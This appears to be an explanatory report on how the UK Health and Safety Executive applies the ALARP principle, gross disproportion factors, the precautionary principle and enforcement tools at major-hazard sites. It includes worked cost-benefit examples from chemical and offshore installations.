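The nuclear values come from evidence HSE gave to the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B power station. The general circular allowed for a minimum of 2 because the estimates are so rough that a factor of 2 may not differ meaningfully from 1. It left the choice of factor between its minimum and maximum to professional judgement. Under the COMAH circular, inspectors could also raise the factor where a hospital, or large numbers of children or elderly people, were nearby and would be hard to evacuate.

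In the checklist and the COMAH circular, 10 is roughly the highest factor that HSE would ask for, but in the general circular it was the lowest that HSE would ask for at the unacceptable boundary. An operator close to that boundary could refuse a measure with a factor of 15 on the first reading, but might have to adopt it on the second. HSE has withdrawn the general circular, so the operator's argument for refusing is now the stronger one.

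The scale also changes abruptly at both ends. For unacceptable risks, HSE wanted action almost regardless of cost. For broadly acceptable ones, the COMAH circular set the factor at zero if the operator followed good practice, though the operator should still consider obvious, cheap measures. A small change in the estimated risk could therefore cut what an operator had to spend from one or two times the value of the benefit to nothing.

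### A worked example

Suppose that a chemical works has 25 years of operation ahead of it. It follows all the relevant good practice, but a release of toxic gas could still kill 30 people, and the operator puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000 a year. A new containment system costing £4m would cut the chance to 1 in 5,000. The calculation, using the value of £1.65m per death prevented that HSE gave for 2008, is as follows:

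- The yearly chance falls by 1/1,000 − 1/5,000 = 0.0008.
- Over 25 years the system averts 0.0008 × 30 × 25 = 0.6 deaths.
- Those 0.6 deaths are worth 0.6 × £1.65m = £0.99m.
- The proportion factor is £4m ÷ £0.99m, or about 4.

The system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because it would cost the operator about £4 for every £1 of benefit. Under the ALARP test, the operator must buy it unless a cost of four times the benefit is grossly disproportionate at this level of risk. If the limit is twice the benefit, the operator need spend no more than £1.98m and can refuse, but if it is ten times, the operator must spend up to £9.9m if necessary and so must buy the system.

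The limit depends on how close the works is to the unacceptable region, and this works is very close. Someone who was always within reach of the gas would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, which is HSE's upper limit for workers and ten times its limit for the public. If the victims include people who live beside the site, the operator can hardly refuse. A worker there 40 hours a week faces about a quarter of that risk, which is in the middle region. If only such workers are in danger, the operator and the inspector would have to argue about where the limit should lie between 2 and 10.

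Societal risk supports the same conclusion. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people is 1 in 5,000 a year. In the COMAH circular, HSE extended this limit to other numbers of deaths by assuming that the tolerable frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, so the limit for 30 or more deaths is about 1 in 3,000 a year. The new system would bring the works from above this limit to below it.

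Now suppose the same accident is a tenth as likely, so the system cuts its chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. The system would then avert 0.06 deaths, worth £99,000, and the factor would be about 40. The operator could refuse the system under any of HSE's published values.

If the accident is ten times more likely, the system cuts its annual chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. This averts 6 deaths, worth £9.9m, and the factor is about 0.4, so even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the system. But the system would not be enough, because an accident of this size once in 500 years is still above the societal limit. HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a justification for an intolerable risk.

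A measure can also have a high factor because it is weak, even though the risk is large. If the £4m system reduced the original 1 in 1,000 chance by only 8%, its factor would again be about 40. The operator could reject that system, but the works would remain at or above HSE's limits, so the operator would have to find something more effective.

The value of £1.65m is out of date. In HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, which it updated on 13 November 2026, the cost of a fatal injury is £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 represents the loss of life itself and £570,000 covers financial costs such as lost output. HSE says these are the values to use in most cases for cost-benefit analysis of health and safety measures, though its checklist for ALARP cases still has a figure from 2003. The three values give these factors for the £4m system:

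| Value per death prevented | Original example | Accident ten times less likely | Accident ten times more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,336,800 (2003) | 5.0 | 50 | 0.50 |
| £1,650,000 (2008) | 4.0 | 40 | 0.40 |
| £2,264,000 (2025 prices) | 2.9 | 29 | 0.29 |

The table assumes that the system costs £4m in today's money. An operator that compared a 2008 price quotation with a 2025 value would make the system look better than it is. The choice of value can still decide a case. The system fails the nuclear inspectors' starting limit of 3 for workers at the 2008 value and narrowly passes it at the current one.

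### What else can change the result

The example counts only deaths, and leaving out injuries understates the benefit. HSE's checklist gives an example of an explosion that would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the explosion is worth £9,283, of which injuries make up 28%. HSE multiplies the total by 10 and concludes that it might be reasonably practicable to spend about £93,000. The sum is small for a disaster on that scale because the estimated chance is so low, and an error in that estimate would change the sum in proportion.

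**Time.** Economists discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight than present ones. HSE's checklist sets a maximum rate of 1.5% a year for health and safety benefits and a minimum of 3.5% for costs, both as of 2003. The rate for benefits is lower because HSE assumes that people value safety more as they become richer. The operator in the example pays the whole £4m at the start, so discounting affects only the benefits. It reduces them to about £0.82m at the 2008 value, which raises the factor from 4.0 to 4.9. The plant's remaining life matters more. If the plant had only five years left, the factor would be about 20, which is one reason why HSE may accept a higher risk at an old plant than at a new one.

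**Damage to the plant.** Suppose the accident would also destroy £100m of the operator's property. The system would then save the operator an average of £2m over 25 years. HSE's checklist subtracts this saving from the cost, which halves the factor to about 2. The COMAH circular instead listed avoided loss of assets among the benefits, which would reduce the factor to about 1.3. The checklist's one exception is that the cost of restoring the damaged plant may count as a benefit if the plant itself has a safety function, such as treating hazardous waste. HSE acknowledges that counting it this way favours safety, because the operator has to spend several pounds for each pound of benefit.

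HSE tells inspectors to compare every option with the present situation. Suppose that a £1m valve would avert 0.5 deaths at the same works, against 0.6 for the £4m system. The valve would cost 1.2 times the value of its benefit and the system 4 times, so if the limit is 10, both pass and the operator must choose the system because it is safer. But the extra £3m averts only 0.1 more deaths, at about 18 times the value of that benefit. An economist would normally look at that extra step and recommend the valve. HSE's interest in sudden changes between design options leaves some room for this argument, but its rule about the lowest remaining risk points towards the system. An operator that had fitted the valve years ago would have a stronger case against buying the system, because the valve would already be part of its present situation.

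Because so many inputs are uncertain, HSE usually expects a sensitivity analysis, which tests whether the conclusion still holds when the inputs change. Some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more, so HSE is not convinced by a result that exceeds the limit by less than a factor of three, unless the operator has already used the extreme values. With a limit of 10 and the current value per death, the result would have to be at least 30, so even the factor of 29 in the table is not quite a convincing reason to refuse.

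HSE also says in its cost-benefit principles that a cost-benefit analysis can never be the only argument that a risk is ALARP. According to the checklist, the analysis cannot excuse "what is evidently poor engineering" either.

### The chemical industry's new guideline

The draft guideline from the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF) turns much of this into a procedure for COMAH sites. A working group of regulators, operators, trade associations and consultants began work on it in September 2021. Neilson and Nicholls describe four stages:

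1. **Identification.** The operator divides the site into areas, lists what happens in each and works out which major accidents are possible. It records a reason for each scenario that it drops.
2. **Analysis.** For each remaining scenario, the operator models how far the harm would reach and estimates how often it would happen. It checks the existing controls against relevant good practice.
3. **Assessment.** The operator adds the scenarios together to find the total risk to the most exposed job on the site and the most exposed place outside it, as well as the societal risk. It compares the totals with HSE's criteria.
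4. **Further measures.** The operator lists possible measures for each scenario, compares costs with benefits, applies a disproportion factor and tests how sensitive the result is. It ends with a list of justified measures and a timetable.

The operator's risks are ALARP only once it has implemented, not just planned, every measure on the final list. The flowchart Neilson and Nicholls presented includes a step for applying the factor but gives no value for it.

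The guideline may widen some operators' assessments. An article by the consultancy RAS in the Tank Storage Association's *Insight* (2026) calls it a common misconception that operators need to assess only accidents that could kill. COMAH defines a major accident by "serious danger to human health", so an assessment must also include serious permanent injury. If an operator has counted only deaths, some of the measures it rejected will now have lower factors.

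CDOIF does not appear to have issued the guideline by early December 2026. According to the RAS article in the magazine's summer issue, the consultation is over, and the working group is still reviewing the comments and intends to publish in the second quarter of 2026. The article nevertheless opens by announcing that the guidance "has arrived". An undated page from ESR Technology, a consultancy that helped to test drafts at working COMAH sites, still describes the guidance as forthcoming.

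RAS expects the regulator to hold operators to the guideline once it is published, but does not expect operators to comply immediately. The guideline would then become good practice for assessing risk. An operator would still have to identify its own further measures and justify the factor it used to reject any of them.

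## What does HSE expect when a hazard is new or cannot be measured?

A duty holder cannot work out a proportion factor without estimating how likely the accident is. In its withdrawn general circular, HSE told inspectors that estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by "an order of magnitude or more". At the chemical works in the earlier example, a tenfold error could decide whether the operator had to buy the new containment system. So even the operator of an ordinary chemical plant may know too little for a cost-benefit analysis to settle the matter. With a new technology, there may be no accident record to start from.

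HSE still expects the duty holder to act in these cases. The duty holder has to use cautious assumptions in place of the missing figures, and HSE gives more weight to the quality of the engineering than to any claim that failure is unlikely.

### Uncertainty and ignorance

In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE distinguishes uncertainty from ignorance. People are uncertain when they know which factors matter but cannot say precisely how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. They are ignorant when they are unaware of some of the factors, for example because they have missed a hazard. HSE addresses ignorance by consulting many disciplines and interested groups, and by sharing its thinking early enough for others to challenge it.

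Uncertainty can come from sparse or unreliable data, in which case an analyst can put confidence limits around a failure rate. It can also come from the model. In HSE's example of a crack growing in the wall of a pressure vessel, engineers have to assume how the metal and its history of stress affect the rate of growth. If they cannot test rival assumptions, they have to rely on expert judgement, and confidence in the answer depends on how the experts were chosen and how their biases were handled. Finally, some systems are so sensitive to their starting conditions that two of them can look the same at the start and end up in different states.

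The sensitivity analysis that HSE expects in cost-benefit cases works best when the problem is sparse data. An operator unsure of a vessel's failure rate can triple it and recalculate. But if the operator's model omits the way the vessel will actually fail, every recalculated answer will contain the same mistake.

Miller describes an accident of this kind in a paper for the process safety conference Hazards 32. The plant's quantitative risk models had focused attention on the areas with the most equipment. They left out a hazard that did not fit their structure or data, although a competent safety engineer could have seen it by walking round the plant. Miller considers the models a root cause of the accident. This is one practitioner's recollection, but it shows how a detailed calculation can make a site less safe if people treat it as a complete account of the danger.

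### The two conditions for precaution

HSE's policy is to apply the precautionary principle to hazards with high scientific uncertainty. Under the best-known version, from the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Others have since extended the principle to human health and safety. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* says the principle has no universally accepted definition and describes the debate about it as polarised.

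HSE invokes the principle when both of these conditions hold:

1. There is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote. The reason can be empirical evidence or a plausible causal hypothesis.
2. The scientific information on consequences and likelihood is so uncertain that nobody can evaluate the possible outcomes with enough confidence to continue the risk assessment.

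There can be good reason for concern even if nobody has been hurt. HSE accepts evidence that the activity resembles others known to carry a substantial risk. It also accepts a sound theoretical explanation of how the harm could occur, peer-reviewed if necessary.

Other parts of government have adopted almost the same test. In January 2020 the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews the evidence behind proposed regulations, published a note on how departments should justify using the principle. The note ranks records of the actual harm as the best reason for expecting harm, followed by records of harm from something analogous, and then a strong theoretical argument, which may be all that is available in a highly novel area. The department should first make every effort to find out more, and it must show that it is unlikely to be able to assess the risk properly, or in time to act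 effectively. A weak evidence base is not enough by itself.

In its general principles for managing risks to the public, the UK Government applies precaution only to harm that may be irreversible. HSE's condition of "serious" harm is wider, since it would also cover a mass poisoning from which all the victims recovered.

HSE wrote its two conditions to explain its decisions as a regulator, such as whether to propose a new regulation. In the general circular, HSE applied them to individual sites and changed the one about uncertainty. Inspectors would invoke the principle if the information was too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a particular measure confidently. This condition is much easier to satisfy than the original. The operator of a chlorine store may know enough to complete a risk assessment and still be unable to say whether the factor for a new containment system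 is 4 or 40. The principle would apply to that store under the circular but probably not under the book.

Because HSE still relies on the book's principles and has withdrawn the circular, the stricter condition is the safer guide to its present policy.

### What replaces the calculation

Once precaution applies, HSE still uses the techniques of risk assessment, but it constructs credible scenarios of how the hazard could cause harm and assumes their likelihood and consequences. The scenarios range from the most likely bad outcome to the worst possible one, depending on the degree of uncertainty. For instance, if scientists suspect that a chemical causes cancer, HSE can assume that exposure will cause cancer, and the chemical then becomes subject to very strict controls. HSE concedes that this assessment is narrower than a full one, but does not consider the limitation serious if the scenarios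 reflect what could really happen.

For a novel hazard, HSE also looks for a similar known hazard that already needs strict control. It adds safety margins when it extrapolates from animals to people. It does not accept "absence of evidence of risk" as evidence that there is no risk, though it gives some weight to a thorough and persistent search that finds nothing.

Where the potential consequences are high, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operational practice than to arguments about the probability of failure. This rule, in paragraph 3.7 of HSE's 2003 good practice document, is the one that most affects duty holders.

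In 2001, when HSE still licensed nuclear power stations, it explained why it would not have licensed a reactor of the type used at Chernobyl. Under certain conditions, fission in that reactor could speed up if the cooling water in the core turned to steam. This would produce more heat when the coolant was already failing to remove enough, and the reaction could accelerate out of control. Even if a designer could argue that the cooling would almost never fail, HSE preferred a reactor that a fault would leave unaffected or make safer. Its second choice was a safeguard that is always in place, and its third was one that has to start up when something goes wrong.

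This preference is practical because an inspector can check from drawings and tests whether a reactor slows down when it loses coolant, but has no comparable way to check a claim that the coolant will fail only once in a million years. Engineering can sometimes make the probability irrelevant. If a control room can be built to withstand the largest explosion possible on the site, nobody needs to know how often one would happen.

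In the general circular, HSE expected operators to implement individual measures that were "prima-facie reasonable" (reasonable on their face) where the uncertainty was large or the worst case would create a significant societal risk. This rule therefore also covered well-understood hazards that could kill many people.

Unlike the similar rule in HSE's COMAH circular, this sentence had no exception for gross disproportion, though HSE kept that test elsewhere in the general circular. This sentence and the test are consistent if the rule is a presumption that the operator can rebut by proving gross disproportion. An operator with poorer data will find that harder to prove, so it will have to accept more of these measures.

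### The offshore industry's three contexts

None of this specifies how uncertain a firm must be before it stops relying on calculation. The offshore oil and gas industry has had a procedure for deciding this since 1999. The consultancy AEA Technology developed it for the operators' association of the time, after consulting HSE, contractors, trade unions and the railway company Railtrack, as Terry describes in *The UKOOA Risk Based Decision Framework*. The procedure placed each decision on a scale from technology to values. Engineers could settle routine decisions using codes and standards. As decisions became more novel or contentious, they depended more on risk analysis, and then on the values of the company and of society, and more senior managers had to take responsibility. Terry thought that society's values were often irrational but that it was dangerous to ignore them.

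The second edition, Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), put a precautionary approach at the far end of the scale, where values had been. Offshore Energies UK, as the industry body is now called, sells a later edition for £250 plus VAT and gives it free to members. OEUK's *Guidance on Risk-Related Decision Making, Issue 3.1*, still has three tiers. In the 2014 edition, these were contexts A, B and C, with the following criteria:

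| | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of activity | Nothing new or unusual; normal business; well understood, with well-defined good practice | New to the organisation or the area; infrequent or non-standard; good practice is poorly defined, or more than one option meets it | New and unproven invention, design or application; prototype or first use; no established good practice for the whole activity |
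| Risk and uncertainty | Well-understood risks; minimal uncertainty | Some uncertainty, but well-established data and methods can assess the risks | Significant uncertainty; unproven data or assessment methods; no consensus among experts |
| Stakeholders | No conflict with company values; no interest from partners; no significant media interest | No conflict with company values; some interest from partners; some people may object; possible local media attention | Possible conflict with company values; significant interest from partners; pressure groups likely to object; adverse national or international coverage likely |
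| What usually settles the decision | Good practice | Engineering risk assessment, often with cost-benefit analysis | A precautionary approach, informed by detailed risk assessment |

In all three contexts, the firm must meet relevant good practice and the risk must not be intolerable. The firm must rule out any option that falls short of good practice before it compares the rest. Oil & Gas UK defines good practice as what competent organisations do to manage "well-understood hazards", so there can be no good practice for an entirely new hazard. But a context C project will usually have familiar parts. The builder of a prototype, for example, must still follow the codes for its pipework and electrical equipment.

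The contexts lie on a continuum, and Oil & Gas UK gives no rule for a decision that meets some criteria for B and others for C. It says a context C decision typically involves enough complexity, uncertainty "or" stakeholder interest to need precaution. On that wording, strong public opposition could move a well-understood risk into context C.

This goes further than HSE's own conditions, neither of which depends on public opinion. In the general circular, HSE told inspectors that operators generally had to consider only the risk of multiple deaths, because HSE dealt with other aspects of public concern when it drew up the regulations. A firm may have good commercial reasons to be more cautious when pressure groups object, but the objection by itself does not make the plant more dangerous. The criteria on unproven technology, unproven methods and disagreement among experts are closer to HSE's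 test and are the most relevant to frontier AI.

The need for precaution can also emerge partway through a decision. HSE advises duty holders to use a range of assessment techniques for complex facilities, and the results may disagree. In 2014 Oil & Gas UK dropped its earlier advice on this point and told firms not to decide by weighting the results. Averaging them would hide the disagreement, which is itself evidence that the firm does not understand the risk. Instead, the firm must re-examine its data and assumptions and check that its techniques were suitable. If significant uncertainty remains, it must invoke the precautionary principle.

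### A new pipeline and an old drainpipe

Oil & Gas UK works through five cases, two of which show where risk assessment gives way to precaution. In the first, an operator plans to connect a new gas well to an existing platform through a pipeline 8 km long and 6 inches in diameter. The operator must decide whether to fit a subsea isolation valve, which sits on the seabed and can cut off the gas if the pipe breaks near the platform.

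Good practice did not settle the question, because some short pipelines in the North Sea had such valves and others did not. The most exposed workers on the platform already faced a risk of death of about 1 in 3,300 each year. Without a valve, the pipeline would add about 1 in 25,000. The total would remain in the middle region of HSE's triangle, so the ALARP test applied to the valve.

The operator's partners took a close interest in the decision, but the well contained very little oil that could pollute the sea, and a similar pipe already ran to the platform without a valve. Oil & Gas UK saw no reason to install the valve if the analysis did not support it, and placed the decision in context B.

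Flames from a broken pipe could at first reach the underside of the workers' refuge and the nearby lifeboats, which favoured fitting the valve. But the well was close enough for the crew to shut it quickly in an emergency, which reduced the valve's benefit. Engineers could weigh these points because they had historical failure rates for pipes of this kind. Their risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis showed that the valve was reasonably practicable over the life of the pipeline, so the operator had to install it. The operator also fitted a spare actuator, the device that moves the valve, because replacing a failed one later would be expensive.

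The context C case involves much older equipment. A gas platform had been running for about 20 years when its operator found that corrosion had weakened its caissons, large vertical pipes that hang from the platform into the sea. If their clamps failed, the waves could quickly break them by fatigue. One caisson, which carried drain water, hung directly above the pipeline that took gas away from the platform. There were normally 76 people on board, but there would be 300 during a planned maintenance campaign, with a floating hotel alongside.

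The operator had no inspection data for the parts of the caisson that mattered most, but it knew that two of its twelve caissons had already failed completely. The gas pipeline's isolation valve was of a type that nobody could test, so it might not close. If the caisson fell and broke the pipeline, gas would surround the whole platform, including its lit flare. This would last about a minute if the valve closed and more than an hour if it did not.

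Since no single estimate was reliable, the operator set a lower and an upper limit for each figure:

- **Caisson failure.** Two failures among twelve caissons over 20 years gave a lower limit of 0.0083 a year. The upper limit was 0.056, on the assumption that ageing had made failure possible only in the last three years.
- **Hitting the pipeline.** A standard analysis of dropped objects put the chance at 17%. That method assumes an object that falls from above the water and may enter it at any angle, whereas this caisson was already in the water and pointing at the pipeline. The upper limit was therefore 100%.
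- **Ignition.** Published data gave a lower limit of 10%. If the isolation valve failed, the upper limit was 100%, because the gas would surround the flare for so long.

Multiplying these limits together gives a frequency for a fire after a valve failure of between once in 7,000 years and once in 18 years. The higher frequency is about 400 times the lower. The operator assumed that such a fire would kill everyone on board.

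Despite that range, the operator concluded that the risk to individual workers was very likely intolerable and the risk of multiple deaths was far above the level at which its own rules required a report to senior management. It shut the platform down. To restart production, it would have to inspect the caisson as far as practicable, install a restraint to hold it if it broke, inspect both frequently, and investigate the isolation valve. Unless it gained confidence in the valve, it would assume the valve did not work. It also had to plan to remove the caisson as soon as it could.

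The operator went back to numerical estimates to judge these conditions. It assumed that the inspections and the restraint would each fail one time in ten, independently, and so would together reduce the risk a hundredfold. The failures may not be independent, because a severe storm could both break a weakened caisson between inspections and overload the restraint.

Both operators assessed the risk and ended up with more protection. The pipeline operator had enough data to work out whether the valve was worth its cost, whereas the platform operator had to act on what it could not rule out. The platform was not new, so a firm can be in context C because it has lost track of the condition of familiar equipment. The criteria also put unproven technology in context C, but none of the five cases involves one, so an innovator has no worked example to follow.

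### Does precaution have a stopping point?

Critics of precaution can object that somebody will always be able to imagine a disaster that nobody can rule out. If uncertainty is a reason to spend more, the most money will go to the least understood dangers. The RPC recognises this risk and warns that officials could take the two conditions out of context and use them to support almost any intervention, including one with little evidence of a problem.

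Oil & Gas UK says a firm's assessment must include at least the worst case that could actually happen, but need not include "hypothetical hazards with no evidence that they may occur". The platform operator had clear evidence of a hazard, because two caissons had broken and there was a pipeline under a third.

The limit is less clear for new technology. HSE accepts a plausible causal hypothesis as good reason to expect harm, and Oil & Gas UK repeats HSE's conditions in the same passage. A hazard that has never occurred can therefore count if there is a convincing explanation of how it would occur. Two sides in a dispute are likely to differ on whether an explanation is a plausible hypothesis or speculation. Peer review can help, but context C includes cases where experts disagree.

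Precaution is also a matter of degree. Oil & Gas UK says it should match both the uncertainty in the assessment and the level of danger believed possible. A firm that is slightly unsure about a minor hazard may need only to assume a higher failure rate. HSE similarly favours stricter measures as uncertainty grows, and considers whether the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. Neither provides a scale, so competent engineers could agree about the uncertainty and still disagree about how much caution it requires.

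Precautionary decisions should be temporary where better information is possible. The RPC expects departments to monitor them and review them when new evidence reduces the uncertainty, sometimes sooner than the usual five years. The platform operator treated its shutdown as temporary and set out what it would have to learn and build before production could resume. This approach isn't possible for a hazard that nobody can investigate further.

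These replies deal with the extreme form of the objection, in which any imaginable disaster justifies any expense, but a problem about cost remains. The law lets a firm leave out a measure if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Yet Oil & Gas UK accepts that, under a precautionary approach, a firm may have to adopt a measure whose cost appears grossly disproportionate. It reasons that the benefit is uncertain too, so the firm cannot show with enough certainty that the risk without the measure is ALARP.

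The answer depends on which estimate the firm uses. Suppose that the platform operator could remove the danger from the caisson for £1m a year, that the isolation valve does not work and that 76 people are on board. At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 per death prevented, the operator's limits give these results:

| Estimate of the risk | Fatal fire expected once in | Yearly value of preventing it | Proportion factor |
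|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 7,000 years | £24,000 | 41 |
| Geometric mean of the limits | 360 years | £480,000 | 2 |
| Upper limit | 18 years | £9.6m | 0.1 |

The operator could refuse the measure at the lower limit under any of HSE's published factors, but at the upper limit the risk would be intolerable and the operator would have to act whatever the cost. At the geometric mean, which the operator used as its middle value, HSE would probably not regard the factor as grossly disproportionate for such a serious risk.

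HSE's guidance supports more than one row. In the general circular, HSE based its proportion factors on "cautious best estimates", which suggests an estimate between the middle and the upper limit. In its book, HSE allows scenarios as severe as the worst possible case when uncertainty is great enough. If the firm uses the upper limit, the apparent conflict with the law mostly disappears, because the cost is disproportionate only on a more optimistic estimate that the firm cannot support.

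That solution needs an upper limit on the probability, and the platform operator had one only because caissons had failed before. For a new hazard, there may be no evidence that the probability is below any particular figure, so a firm that assumed the worst would have to treat the accident as certain. If the accident could kill 1,000 people, preventing it would be worth about £2.3bn even before the firm applied a proportion factor, and hardly any safeguard would be too expensive. Neither HSE nor Oil & Gas UK sets a ceiling for that case.

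When a hazard is new or cannot be measured, HSE recognises that the choice may be whether to allow the activity at all. It does not accept that a firm may pursue any activity simply because measures exist to control the risks, particularly when estimates of those risks are very uncertain. HSE considers a ban where the benefits cannot justify the risks.

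## How do inspectors enforce a demand that no code contains?

HSE can order a firm to stop work, but inspectors usually try to agree with the firm what more it should do. At major hazard sites, that discussion centres on the safety report. If they cannot agree, inspectors can use legal powers that do not depend on a published code, though HSE expects them to do so more sparingly when no code supports the demand.

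### From safety report to inspection

Suppose the chemical works in the earlier example is an upper-tier COMAH site that must submit a revised safety report. Its regulator is the COMAH competent authority, which consists of HSE and the environmental regulator acting jointly. According to the authority's 2015 guide for operators, *Understanding COMAH*, an inspector meets the operator at least six months before the report is due and goes through any corrections outstanding from the last assessment.

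Specialists then assess the report. They have separate criteria for accident prediction, safety management, mechanical engineering, control systems, process safety, human factors, the environment and emergency response, according to HSE's *Competent Authority procedures and delivery guides*.

Inspectors check the operator's measures against relevant good practice. The Chemical Engineer's *COMAaaargH! COMAH Reports Gone Wrong* advises operators to find out what most companies in their sector do and to justify their own arrangements by comparison. Regulators commonly challenge reports that omit this comparison. The comparison is not enough on its own, because a common practice may still fall short of good practice.

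The assessors also ask what more the operator could do and why it has not done it. In the withdrawn general circular, HSE required the whole team to look for further measures and to meet the operator face to face whenever the societal risk was appreciable. The team would discuss any measure that looked reasonable and agree what to do about it. If the operator argued that the cost was grossly disproportionate, the team had to judge the argument collectively, so that no single inspector could impose a safeguard they happened to favour. HSE expected to reach the vast majority of decisions fairly quickly.

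The regulators aim to send their conclusions within four months, or six if the operator has made significant changes. For a new site they allow 12 months, and they must assess the report before the site starts operating. After reviewing a revised report, they inspect the site within six to nine months to check whether it matches the report.

The inspectors' report can contain both actions and recommendations. The operator must carry out the actions to comply with the law, and has four weeks to say how it will do so. Recommendations go beyond the legal minimum, so the operator need not follow them, and the inspectors will not check whether it does.

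Where no code exists, inspectors use the ALARP judgement to decide whether to list a measure as an action or a recommendation. If they think the £4m containment system is reasonably practicable, it is an action. If they accept that its cost is grossly disproportionate but would still like to see it, they can only recommend it. HSE's *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2015) requires inspectors to separate legal requirements from advice in this way.

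### The legal powers

An operator may refuse to carry out an action, or an inspector may find a danger that cannot wait for a discussion. The regulators then have these tools:

| Tool | When the regulators can use it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Advice or a letter | The firm is breaking the law, or could do better than the law requires | The firm may ignore advice, but ignoring a warning about a breach can lead to stronger action |
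| Improvement notice | The inspector believes that the firm is breaking the law | The firm has at least 21 days to put things right; an appeal suspends the notice |
| Prohibition notice | The inspector believes that an activity involves, or would involve, a risk of serious personal injury | The firm must stop the activity, at once or from a set date, until it has dealt with the risk; an appeal suspends the notice only if the tribunal says so |
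| Refusal of an offshore safety case | The case does not show that the risks are ALARP | The operator does not get the permission it needs |
| Prohibition of operation under COMAH | The site's precautions are seriously deficient | The regulators must stop the site from operating |
| Prosecution | There has been a serious breach of the law | A criminal court decides the case; in Scotland, HSE can only recommend prosecution |

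Failing to comply with either kind of notice is a crime.

A prohibition notice depends least on codes, because the inspector does not have to show a breach of the law. It can also cover an activity that has not started. But it is a blunt way to get one extra safeguard at a plant that otherwise follows good practice.

An improvement notice suits that purpose better, but is harder to write without a code. HSE's *Drafting notices* says inspectors should normally specify precise measures, while leaving the firm free to choose others that achieve the same standard. HSE's *Conditions for a valid notice* adds that the firm should be able to tell when it has complied, without depending on the inspector's approval. If a British Standard covers the equipment, the inspector can refer to it. At the chemical works, the inspector would have to define the required standard in the notice itself, perhaps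 as the largest release of gas the system may let through.

### How the authority of a standard affects enforcement

Inspectors choose between these tools with the help of HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, which HSE calls a guide rather than a strict set of rules. The regulators also use it at COMAH sites, according to the Environment Agency's *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, updated in April 2026.

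The inspector estimates the actual risk and the "benchmark" risk that would remain if the firm met the relevant standard. The difference is the risk gap, which can be extreme, substantial, moderate or nominal. For example, an unguarded bar spinning on a lathe will probably cause a serious injury, whereas nobody can touch a properly guarded one, so the gap is extreme. The gap depends on the potential for harm, even if nobody has been hurt.

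The inspector then considers the authority of the standard that best describes what the firm should have done:

- **Defined** standards are minimum requirements in Acts, regulations, orders and Approved Codes of Practice.
- **Established** standards include other codes linked to legislation, and published or well-known standards that HSE, industry or other bodies regard as necessary to meet a general duty.
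- **Interpretative** standards come from HSE specialists but are not generally available, or from inspectors' own reasoning from first principles.

The gap and the authority of the standard together give the response that HSE would initially expect:

| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
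| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| Nominal | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

HSE's *Enforcement decision*, which answers questions about the model, says inspectors should apply first principles where there is no legal standard or apparent guidance. A demand based on first principles is always interpretative. If inspectors rated the gap at the chemical works as substantial, they would normally send a letter about the containment system, whereas they would normally serve a notice if a British Standard had required the system. HSE considers this difference proportionate because a firm that ignores a well-known standard deserves stricter treatment than one that had little guidance to follow.

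A letter can still lead to stronger enforcement later, because HSE counts earlier letters and verbal warnings as part of a firm's enforcement history, which can raise the next response by one level. Related accidents, a poor inspection record, or evidence that the firm broke the law to save money can have the same effect. A good record can lower the response.

HSE normally expects a prosecution if a breach of the law causes a death, and inspectors must reconsider any such case where its Enforcement Management Model indicates a milder response. A firm could therefore face trial over a missing safeguard that would have led only to a letter from an inspector if nobody had died.

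Inspectors also deal with any risk of serious personal injury before they consult the table. They can serve a prohibition notice, or seize a dangerous article or substance and make it safe. They take account of relevant standards, but the ranking of those standards does not limit their response.

The model's scale for likelihood has only four levels: probable, possible, remote and negligible. That is enough for a lathe, but it could miss the improvement at the chemical works, where the new system would cut the chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 5,000. An inspector who called both chances "remote" would find no gap. HSE has a separate guide to applying the model to hazardous substances.

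Different rules apply where a firm needs HSE's permission, for example through a licence or an offshore safety case. Inspectors compare what the firm does with the document on which the permission rests, and the authority of the underlying standard is no longer a factor in the table. HSE may revoke the permission for a serious contravention. Once a firm has written a further measure into such a document, inspectors can enforce it as firmly as a measure from a British Standard. But if the document omits the measure and the firm fully complies with the document, the expected response is no action, except perhaps a review of the document. Inspectors therefore have a strong reason to raise further measures while they are still assessing the case.

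### Benchmarking a site when good practice is new

The COMAH regulators are currently inspecting sites for the risk of major accidents triggered by floods, storms, heat and other natural events, which climate change may make more frequent or severe. Much of the good practice on these hazards is recent. Inspectors use the COMAH Competent Authority's guide, *Inspection of COMAH Operator Natech and climate change adaptation*, and the initial inspections under it include work in 2025/26. "Natech" is short for a technological accident triggered by a natural hazard.

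At a higher-hazard site, the first inspection takes about three days, with one day to prepare, one to inspect and one to write up the findings. Inspectors ask in advance for the operator's accident prevention policy, its procedure for identifying hazards, and its improvement and emergency plans. They compare these documents with an industry guideline from CDOIF and international standards on adapting to climate change.

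Under the CDOIF guideline, the operator of a plant with a long life ahead should first look for accidents that could happen in a world on course to be 4°C warmer than before industrialisation. It should then assess those accidents under present conditions, on a path to 2°C of warming by 2050, and on a path to 4°C by 2100. Inspectors do not expect precise probabilities for future risk. An operator that lacks data may include gathering the data in its improvement plan, but may not use the lack of data to postpone a decision indefinitely.

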